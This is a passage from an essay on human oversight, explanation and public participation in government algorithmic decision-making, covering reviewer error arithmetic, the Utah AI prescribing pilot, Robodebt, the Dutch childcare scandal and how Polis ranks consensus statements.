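Workload makes this worse. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Some only had to say whether a suggestion was wrong, and others also had to correct any error they reported. The second group accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because reporting an error made more work for them. Overriding a system in a public office often has the same drawback, since a caseworker has to justify disagreement in writing but can agree with a click. In an extreme case reported by ProPublica in 2023, doctors at the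 private insurer Cigna rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review worth having. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, it took only a few months to appear, even in doctors with years of practice.

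In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green compared 41 policies from around the world with the evidence on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, others stressed that officials could always overrule the software, and others required meaningful human input. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Worse, the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

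### When review adds errors

Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer then checks all 1,000 and corrects 30 of the errors, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions. The agency ends up with 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 errors, 15 more than it would have had without her review.

She isn't especially bad at her job. She changes 30% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. Her difficulty is that there are nine times as many right decisions for her to spoil. In general, let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its sound decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

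*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

or, put another way, if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example she is six times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, and she needs to be more than nine times as likely. There is a simpler way to check this where a claim can only be granted or refused. Review helps if more than half of the reviewer's changes are correct. Here only 30 out of 75 are.

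Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If the algorithm errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, and if it errs in 1%, more than 99 times as likely. She will probably also get worse at spotting errors as they become rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time when only one in 100 did. This fits a 2024 analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, and the losses came mainly where the AI was better.

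Counting errors equally can be misleading, though. If the 30 errors she corrects are wrongful refusals and the 45 she introduces are wrongful payments, her review is worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, which many people would think it is. An agency could get the same benefit in less time by having her review only refusals.

It could also send her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the algorithm marks 200 of the 1,000 claims as uncertain, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them. If she is as accurate as before, she corrects 18 of those errors and wrongly changes 7 of the 140 correct decisions. That leaves 89 errors in total, and she reviews only a fifth of the claims. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky reached a similar policy from a fact-checking experiment. Under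 their policy, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Participants made less effort when they could see that the AI was confident.

However, this arrangement leaves 40 errors that nobody will review, all in cases where the algorithm's confidence score was high. Because no human is involved in those 800 decisions, they would be solely automated under the GDPR, and the agency would need one of the exceptions. Using reviewers where they improve accuracy most therefore doesn't give everybody a human decision, and an agency that wants both may have to pay for a second group of staff.

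### Utah's disappearing doctor

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample. (Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.)

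Utah sensibly began with a mild condition and low-risk drugs, and put the closest supervision at the start, when people know least about how the system behaves. But the number of patients treated isn't in itself evidence that the AI treats them well. Each reduction in checking ought to depend on what earlier checks found and how much harm an undetected error could do.

Checking 100 patients can rule out only fairly common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Seeing none in 500 patients would rule out an error rate above about 0.6% with the same confidence. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for a while for a cream that might irritate someone's skin, but even 0.6% would be far too high for a drug that can damage an unborn child. Utah's list leaves out the acne pills that carry this risk.

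These figures also assume that the physicians notice the mistakes. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may just agree with it, as the doctors in Pakistan often did, and a hundred approvals would then be weak evidence that the AI chose well. Utah could get much better evidence about both the AI and its reviewers if physicians prescribed for some patients before seeing the AI's choice and other physicians settled any disagreements.

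The change from approval to later review also requires that an error can still be corrected when the physician sees the decision, because the patient may already be using the drug by then. The last change, to reviewing only a sample, depends on how quickly the sample would reveal a new fault. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update introduces an error that affects 1% of patients. The physician has about an 18% chance of seeing an affected patient each week. On average, it would take between five and six weeks to see the first one, and by then the AI would have made the error with more than 20 patients. A larger sample after every update would shorten this delay, and so would a return to full approval whenever the error rate rose above a limit agreed in advance.

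Someone other than the company should probably judge whether the evidence is good enough, since the company saves money each time a physician does less. The same goes for an understaffed benefits agency.

### Decisions kept for people

Many people would refuse to remove humans from some decisions, however good the evidence for doing so. The usual examples are criminal verdicts and taking children from their parents. Reserving a decision for people goes further than requiring human review, because a person must make the decision, not just approve it.

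One argument for reserving decisions for people is that someone should have to answer for them. A parent who loses custody of a child can demand that the person responsible defend the decision, but a program can't be ashamed of itself or lose its job. Another is that people can show mercy and make exceptions. A jury may acquit someone who is technically guilty because the law would be cruel in that case, an exception no one could have written into a program beforehand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Jurors know they could one day be defendants, and the two count software's inability to be in that position as a reason against letting it judge, even if its verdicts were more accurate.

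In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several justifications for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the wish for individual treatment. He finds that none of them supports such a right. Humans are often less accurate than machines, they also classify people by rough generalisations, and they make many decisions without giving reasons or a hearing. Huq would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce by having the system tested for error and bias.

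Huq seems right to reject a general right to a human decision, which would cover even speeding tickets. But his alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, works best where the machine can be tested against recorded outcomes, and the gravest decisions often have none. Courts have no independent record of which defendants were guilty, and when a court removes a child, nobody finds out what would have happened at home. "Beyond reasonable doubt" and "the best interests of the child" also depend partly on values, so people would still disagree about how to apply them even if they knew every fact. A machine can give a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that a child will be injured, but that doesn't settle how much risk justifies removing the child.

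That supports reserving the judgment for people while letting software supply some of the evidence. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, workers made the decisions, and injuries fell when they saw an algorithm's predictions. The drawback is that some people will suffer from human mistakes that a machine would have avoided. An innocent defendant convicted by a prejudiced jury gets little comfort from knowing that the jurors could have been on trial themselves. If software became clearly better at telling the guilty from the innocent, a legal system that reserved the verdict for people should at least let the defendant show them the software's conclusion.

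Some governments already reserve decisions for people. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality. American courts are more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. The French rule is easier to enforce, because a judge who has seen a score can't easily know how much it influenced her.

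The EU's AI Act bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, though police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Unlike Article 14, this ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Other laws reserve only a single step for people. A California law in force since 2025 lets health insurers use AI in handling requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary, which is the step where an error would hurt the patient most.

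Governments have also withdrawn systems altogether. In 2022, Oregon's child welfare agency stopped using an algorithm to help screen reports of neglect, after the Associated Press reported concerns about racial disparities in the Allegheny program that had inspired it. In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition. Such a ban leaves officials to decide as they did before, which is an improvement only if they decided reasonably well.

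A law that reserves a decision for a person can also have little effect in practice. If a judge spends a few minutes on each file and approves 99% of the removals that a program recommends, the judge may contribute little more than a signature. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision if it settles the result in almost every case, and hold that the agency had broken the rule.

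### Giving reviewers a real part

Human review is meaningful participation when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and sometimes changes it.

Reviewers need information that the software lacks, as the Allegheny staff had. They should also read the file and record their own view before they see the recommendation, at least in a random share of cases, because it is hard to disagree with an answer after reading it. An agency can estimate how much time reviewers need by timing the same staff on similar cases without the software. If their review with the software takes a tenth as long, they are probably not reviewing the whole case.

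Caseworkers need practice to stay competent. The Polish doctors' results suggest that caseworkers should regularly decide some claims without the software, which also gives the agency a way to keep operating if it has to switch the software off. Their authority to override the software depends largely on which decisions they have to explain. If an override requires a written justification and an approval doesn't, staff will learn to approve. Requiring a sentence of explanation for both, or for neither, would remove that bias.

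An agency can test whether reviewers change the right decisions by planting known errors among the real cases, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests, and by having a second person decide a sample of the overridden cases without knowing what the reviewer did. If fewer than half of the overrides are right, and the mistakes they add are at least as serious as the ones they remove, the agency should narrow the review or improve it. Green would go further and require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit that evidence for public approval. That would shift the burden of proof from the claimant, who can't run these tests, to the agency.

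A reviewer who meets all these conditions still examines one file at a time. She may notice that the software keeps refusing seasonal workers, but correcting each refusal leaves the fault in place for every case she doesn't see. She can influence the rule behind the decisions only if someone who can change or suspend the software has to answer her report. The seasonal workers may have noticed the pattern before she did, but that helps them only if they can require her to investigate it.

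## Explanation and appeal

Seasonal workers whose claims the software keeps refusing may notice the pattern before any caseworker does, because their friends on the same farm got the same letter. But it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it.

A claimant who asks why she was refused may mean different things. She may want to know how the system works, for instance that it adds up points and refuses claims above a limit. She may want the reason for her own refusal, such as missing payslips. Or she may want a justification of the rule, which would tell her why missing payslips should count against anybody. An agency can fully answer any one of these questions without answering the others. If the agency has her facts wrong, she needs the reason for her own refusal. If she thinks its priorities are wrong, she needs the justification, which more detail about her own file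 can't provide.

### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have reversed a decision. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan might be told that they would have got it if their income had been twice as high. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in 2018.

Suppose an agency's software refuses any benefit claim that scores 60 points or more. It gives 4 points for each £1,000 of savings, 5 for each missing payslip, and 2 for each month by which the claimant falls short of a year at her address. Maria has £7,000 in savings, four missing payslips and five months at her address. Her score is

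4 × 7 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 62

and the software refuses her claim.

To find a counterfactual, the agency creates many slightly altered versions of Maria's claim and runs each through the software. It excludes changes that nobody could make, such as being ten years younger. From the versions that the software would grant, it picks the one closest to her actual facts. The agency doesn't need to see the formula, so the method also works on a model with millions of internal numbers.

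Three single changes would have brought Maria below 60. She could have had just under £6,500 in savings, found one of the payslips, or spent two more months at her address. (One more month would leave her on exactly 60, which is still a refusal.)

It isn't obvious which of these is the smallest, because pounds, payslips and months have no common unit. A common solution is to divide each change by *s*, the amount by which that fact typically varies among claimants, and add up the results:

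distance = Σ |new value − actual value| / *s*

If savings typically vary by £5,000, missing payslips by 2 and time at an address by 24 months, the three distances are about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.08. The agency would therefore tell Maria to wait two months. But she might lose the flat if she waits, and she might have a payslip in a drawer. Supplying it would then take almost no effort, even though that change has the largest distance. The agency could list all three changes, but with dozens of facts there would be too many combinations to list, and somebody would have to choose which ones to tell her about.

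Maria can't learn from any of the three whether the rule is fair. Software that refused everyone whose first name began with M would also produce a correct counterfactual, with only a very small change to her details. Maria learns that one more payslip would have saved her claim, but not why the agency treats missing payslips as a warning sign when some farms hardly ever issue them.

Like the borrower, Maria can at least spot a wrong fact. If she has only £5,000 in savings, she has grounds to appeal, since the correct figure would lower her score to 54. Chomanski objects that she must still trust the method that produced the explanation. That objection is easier to meet if the agency lets her or a charity run altered claims through the software, because she could then check for herself that a payslip would have made the difference.

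### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian case shows that Chomanski's worry is a practical one. A mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the agency told her nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records clear signs that the agency's information was also false, because it showed CK to have very good credit when the actual profiling had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

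The Austrian court trying to enforce the ruling appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the formula and the value it assigned to each fact about her. The expert thought the agency should also supply the scores that the same calculation had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula and values. This is a good answer to Chomanski, but it would give CK information about other people.

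The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that someone in CK's position has "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency can't meet this duty by sending her an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, essentially a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

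CK doesn't have to trust the company's explanation or learn statistics to check it, because a judge can check it for her. But the right comes from the GDPR's rules on decisions made by software alone, so Maria may not be able to use it if a caseworker played a meaningful part in refusing her claim.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and governments can make exceptions. The explanation may also contain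 little information. An agency might claim to have complied by telling Maria that the software flagged her records as incomplete and a caseworker agreed.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives the original starting date, 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that this year's amendment left that general date unchanged. But the amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems, the only ones Article 86 concerns, to December 2027. An agency could therefore argue that the right has nothing to apply to until then. For now, Maria would be safer relying on the GDPR.

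### Explanations owed to the public

All these rights belong to the person affected. Lazar's 2022 paper *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* argues that people who exercise power owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. In his view, power needs proper procedures and authority as well as good ends. A community can grant that authority and enforce those procedures only if its members can find out whether officials respect them. Officials who rely on software must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge.

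Lazar thinks authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it. In one example, a town appoints 1,000 special constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish but can't prove he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constable any authority.

On this view, an agency needn't explain every refusal as long as it can when asked, and it may often explain the system as a whole. The explanation should cover the rules the system applies, the evidence it uses, and the people who made the choices, traced back to someone citizens authorised. It should also show whether a result is fragile, as Maria's refusal is, because one payslip would have reversed it.

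One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test the drug in trials, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. A benefits agency under orders to save money may not want what Maria wants, and often nobody has an independent record of who was eligible.

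Another objection is that people who understand a system can game it. Lazar answers that officials can explain such a system to elected representatives in private, as an army would explain its targeting software. This is reasonable for armies but weaker for benefits, because the seasonal workers would never see the rule, and they may be the only people who know that farms don't issue payslips.

### Pamuk's alternative

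The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks who gains power when an agency explains itself. She grants that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but argues that it also gives whoever selects it power over how they live. She imagines child protection software that tells parents how to keep their child. Some of its advice, such as keeping appointments, might be easy to follow, but it might also tell them to give up alcohol, have psychiatric treatment or move house. They would probably obey even if the advice made no sense to them, and their obedience would make the model more accurate and harder to reform.

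Pamuk's real example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. It uses AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. A student could learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases to delete to keep her visa. That would help her, but it would also make other students afraid to speak, and nobody would learn how the government had defined support for terrorism.

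Publishing the model's details has a different drawback, which is that few people can read them. Experts therefore often build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and explain that instead. The imitation may leave out something important, and the experts who decide what to simplify often work for the company that sold the system. Transparency thus helps experts find errors but makes everyone else dependent on them. Allegheny County, for example, has been unusually open about its child welfare program, and the main result has been a dispute among researchers about whether it is biased. Pamuk complains that officials have never defended the choices behind the program in a forum that would reach the families it scores.

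She proposes "system-level justification". Officials would have to defend in public what the system is for, what it optimises, how well it does so, which errors they accept, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by political standards such as fairness, through hearings, protests, the press and elections. In Maria's case, the agency would have to say how many eligible seasonal workers the payslip rule excludes, how many wrongful payments it prevents, and why the agency thinks the trade-off is justified.

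Pamuk's best evidence is the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled their A-level exams. It combined each school's past results with the school's ranking of its pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. A counterfactual explanation for such a student would have been that she needed to rank higher in her class. People became angry when they could see how the government's aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years had disadvantaged certain schools. After protests the government abandoned the grades, and two senior officials left their posts.

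Pamuk adds that this algorithm passed Lazar's tests because a minister had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate unlawfully. This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also requires power to serve justified ends and wants the value judgments behind a system on the public record. But she is right that a citizen could confirm the procedures were proper without finding out which schools had lost out.

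Lazar denies that justification can replace explanation. An official can give excellent reasons for a system that in fact works quite differently, and people need explanations most when a decision is unjustified. Pamuk's proposal still relies partly on experts, because somebody has to count the seasonal workers. But journalists and claimants' groups can argue about a published count far more easily than about a model's internal numbers.

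### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple income test. From 2016, software compared tax office records of benefit recipients' yearly income with the fortnightly income they had declared when claiming. When the figures didn't match, the recipient was asked to explain the difference. If she didn't reply or had no records, the software spread her yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

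Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She earned nothing during her claim, but her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software would calculate that the government had overpaid her in every fortnight of her claim.

Officials used to check such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Lazar notes that the errors fell disproportionately on those least able to afford them, and uses the scheme as an example of software applying a rule it should not have applied.

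People won individual appeals, but the rule stayed the same. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding public ruling, but the government didn't bring one and kept sending letters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme that year and recommended improvements but didn't halt it. The rule changed only after the state's legal aid service brought a test case in the Federal Court for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action then won repayment and compensation for the other people affected.

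Each of these people would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that they would owe nothing if they sent in their payslips. Some would have found their payslips, but the unlawful rule would still have applied to the rest.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software did less in the Dutch case. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a model trained on past files to score benefit applications for the risk of mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials had to check the high-scoring files without knowing why the model had picked them.

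The officials then applied their own harsh rule, which required parents to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. If parents were short by even a small amount, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often many thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Not all of these cases came from the model, because fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

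Individual appeals mostly failed here, and it was left to the press and parliament to hold the government to account. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it changed its position and ended the rule. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and from 2018 reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, with help from a few members of parliament, uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

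Australia automated both the accusation of debt and the calculation of the amount, while the Netherlands automated only the choice of whom to check. In both countries, people under suspicion had to prove their innocence, which was hardest for those with irregular work or poor records. Better explanations would have helped some of them, but moving the burden of proof to the agency would have helped far more. An agency that has to produce evidence of a debt before collecting it can't treat missing paperwork as proof.

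### Registers and shared complaints

Few people appeal, so even a fair appeal system corrects few wrong decisions by itself. If an agency's rule causes it to wrongly refuse 10,000 claims, 3% of the claimants appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 240 decisions and leaves 9,760 standing. A successful challenge to the rule could correct them all, but somebody has to know the rule exists to bring one.

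Many Dutch cities now publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined an unnamed city's register in August 2026. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, a program that turns benefits law into rules and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. The researchers had city officials, ombudsman staff and campaigners try to work out from Avola's entry how the city keeps the program safe.

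The entry omitted most of what someone challenging a decision would need, and a member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". For instance, the entry confirmed that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments found. The researchers obtained the one on rights, which included a question about how the city measured errors. The answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, so nobody may ever look at them together and notice a pattern.

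The study covered one program and had eight participants, none of them benefit claimants. The researchers identified possible failures but did not observe actual harms. They also mention evidence that registers help inside government, because an agency must find its algorithms and think about their risks before it can list them. The campaigners expected that people like themselves, ombudsmen, journalists and academics would be the ones to file freedom of information requests, which suggests that these groups are a better audience for a register than individual claimants. A register written for these groups would publish the assessments, the error rates, and the number of complaints that succeed.

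Pamuk might object that this creates another group of experts for claimants to depend on, but it matters whom those experts answer to. A Dutch municipal ombudsman reports to the elected city council, and the city has to cooperate with an investigation, whereas a contractor explaining its own product answers to its shareholders.

Each of these institutions has limits. Ombudsmen can usually only recommend, and reporters need a story that people will read. Courts can strike a rule down, but only after somebody sues, and they can be wrong for years, as the Council of State was. The institutions are more effective when they can build on each other's work, which requires agencies to group complaints by the rule involved and tribunals to publish their decisions. If the Australian government had also been required to either suspend a rule once a tribunal rejected it or appeal at once, Carney's ruling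 might have ended Robodebt more than two years earlier.

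## Citizens deciding together what the algorithms should do

Tribunals, ombudsmen and reporters usually get involved only after a rule has harmed somebody. Citizens could help set the rule beforehand. Under this proposal, a claimant doesn't need to take part in every decision about her benefits, as long as she and other citizens have decided together what the software is for, what it may not do, and whether the agency may keep using it. They would also decide questions that data can't settle, such as how much worse it is to refuse an eligible claimant than to pay an ineligible one.

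Public consultations helped shape how the United States allocates kidneys for transplant, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* In the early 2000s, people worried that the existing system was unfair to the elderly and overlooked how urgently some patients needed a kidney. Patients, doctors and advocates debated these problems in the consultations, which led to a new formula that weighs ten variables. A patient on the waiting list has no say in who gets the next kidney, but people like her helped decide what the formula should value. The process took many years, and much of the interest in using AI for public consultation comes from the hope of doing it faster.

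### Assemblies, juries and unions

Organisers of a citizens' assembly pick members by lot, usually in a way that makes the group resemble the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Belgium held an assembly in early 2024, when 60 people met over three weekends and advised the government on how Europe should approach AI.

Two citizens' juries in England considered a question very close to Danaher's. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues had 36 jurors spend five days comparing accurate systems that couldn't provide explanations with less accurate ones that could. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. They needed no technical training to make this sensible distinction.

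But 36 people can't settle the matter for everyone else. Lafont would object that the rest of the public would be deferring blindly to a group they couldn't overrule. An assembly can avoid this problem by examining a question and leaving the decision to the public. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the whole electorate then voted on it in 2018.

Participatory design involves the people a system will affect in designing it. In the 1980s, Scandinavian researchers and newspaper workers used it in the UTOPIA project to design computer tools for the workers' trade. Pandey and Saxena emphasise that trade unions backed the project and secured a legal agreement, so the workers already had power when they began working with the designers. Designers elsewhere adopted the workshops but often left out the unions. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers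 on participation in AI, which found that most projects only consulted people. One public-sector director said sharing power "feels a little foreign".

### How Polis finds agreement

Assemblies and workshops have to be small because discussion takes time. Polis, a free program for online consultations, gives up most of the discussion so that thousands of people can take part. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 voters each.

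The organiser typically starts with about 23 short statements. Participants see one at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

Polis then groups people by how they voted. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses these to place everyone on a flat map, near others who voted like them. Polis then looks for clusters on the map using k-means, which places a few centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries this with two to five groups and picks one of the resulting groupings.

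To find statements with broad support, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting too much. If only three members of a group have voted on a statement and all three agreed, the estimate is 4/5 instead of 1. If nobody has voted, it is 1/2. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes this as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority".

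Suppose a city consults 1,000 people about facial recognition, and Polis sorts them into groups of 800 and 200. With groups this large, the extra 1 and 2 make almost no difference.

| Statement | Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police may scan faces at any public event | 90% | 20% | 760 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Police may scan faces only with a warrant | 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

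The warrant statement ranks higher, although 160 fewer people agree with it. In an ordinary vote, the other statement would win whenever the larger group made up more than about 57% of the participants. The ranking formula gives good protection to a minority that the police might target. But it would also protect 200 landlords who objected to a rule against landlord fraud, because the ranking doesn't depend on why a group objects.

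*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different formula, ranking statements by their lowest level of agreement in any group. The warrant statement wins on that measure too. However, a statement with 95% support in one group and 55% in the other would beat the warrant statement on Polis's score (0.52 against 0.36) but lose on the lowest level of agreement (55% against 60%). Whoever picks the formula therefore decides how much a large gain in support from one group can make up for a small loss from another.

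The scores also depend on how Polis draws the groups. Suppose statement X has 90% support in the first group and 50% in the second, while statement Y has 60% and 70%. X wins, with 0.45 against 0.42. Now suppose Polis splits the second group into two equal halves. X has 80% support in one half and 20% in the other, and Y has 70% in both. X's score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14, and Y wins with 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.29, although nobody has changed their vote.

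This could easily happen in practice. Polis updates its groups as votes come in and starts each calculation from the last one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which people voted. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations, usually increasing. Neither number is necessarily the right one. Polis also can't choose fewer than two groups, so it may report a division even among people who mostly agree.

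### Letting the public write a model's rules

Developers of language models have used similar methods to consult the public about how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Polis identified two groups among the participants. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores, up to a limit of 95 different ideas, and turned them into principles for training a model. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had proposed it. That was reasonable, but it left the researchers to decide when two people had meant the same thing.

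The public had little effect on the models that Anthropic sold. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated, and recommended looking for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In August 2025, OpenAI compared its rules for its models with the views of about 1,000 people around the world, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

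Each company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and the participants could not make it adopt the rest. If a government agency uses one of these models to advise on benefit claims, citizens will be subject to some rules they had no part in making.

### The Habermas Machine

An agency can learn from Polis that people disagree with a statement, but not why. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to work with people's reasons as well. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 adults in Britain.

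The participants worked mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible statements for the group, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write revised drafts for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the participants never spoke to one another.

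For comparison, 75 groups had one member act as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after hearing criticism.

The experiments also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. It didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

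The machine's statements reflected minority opinions. When a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

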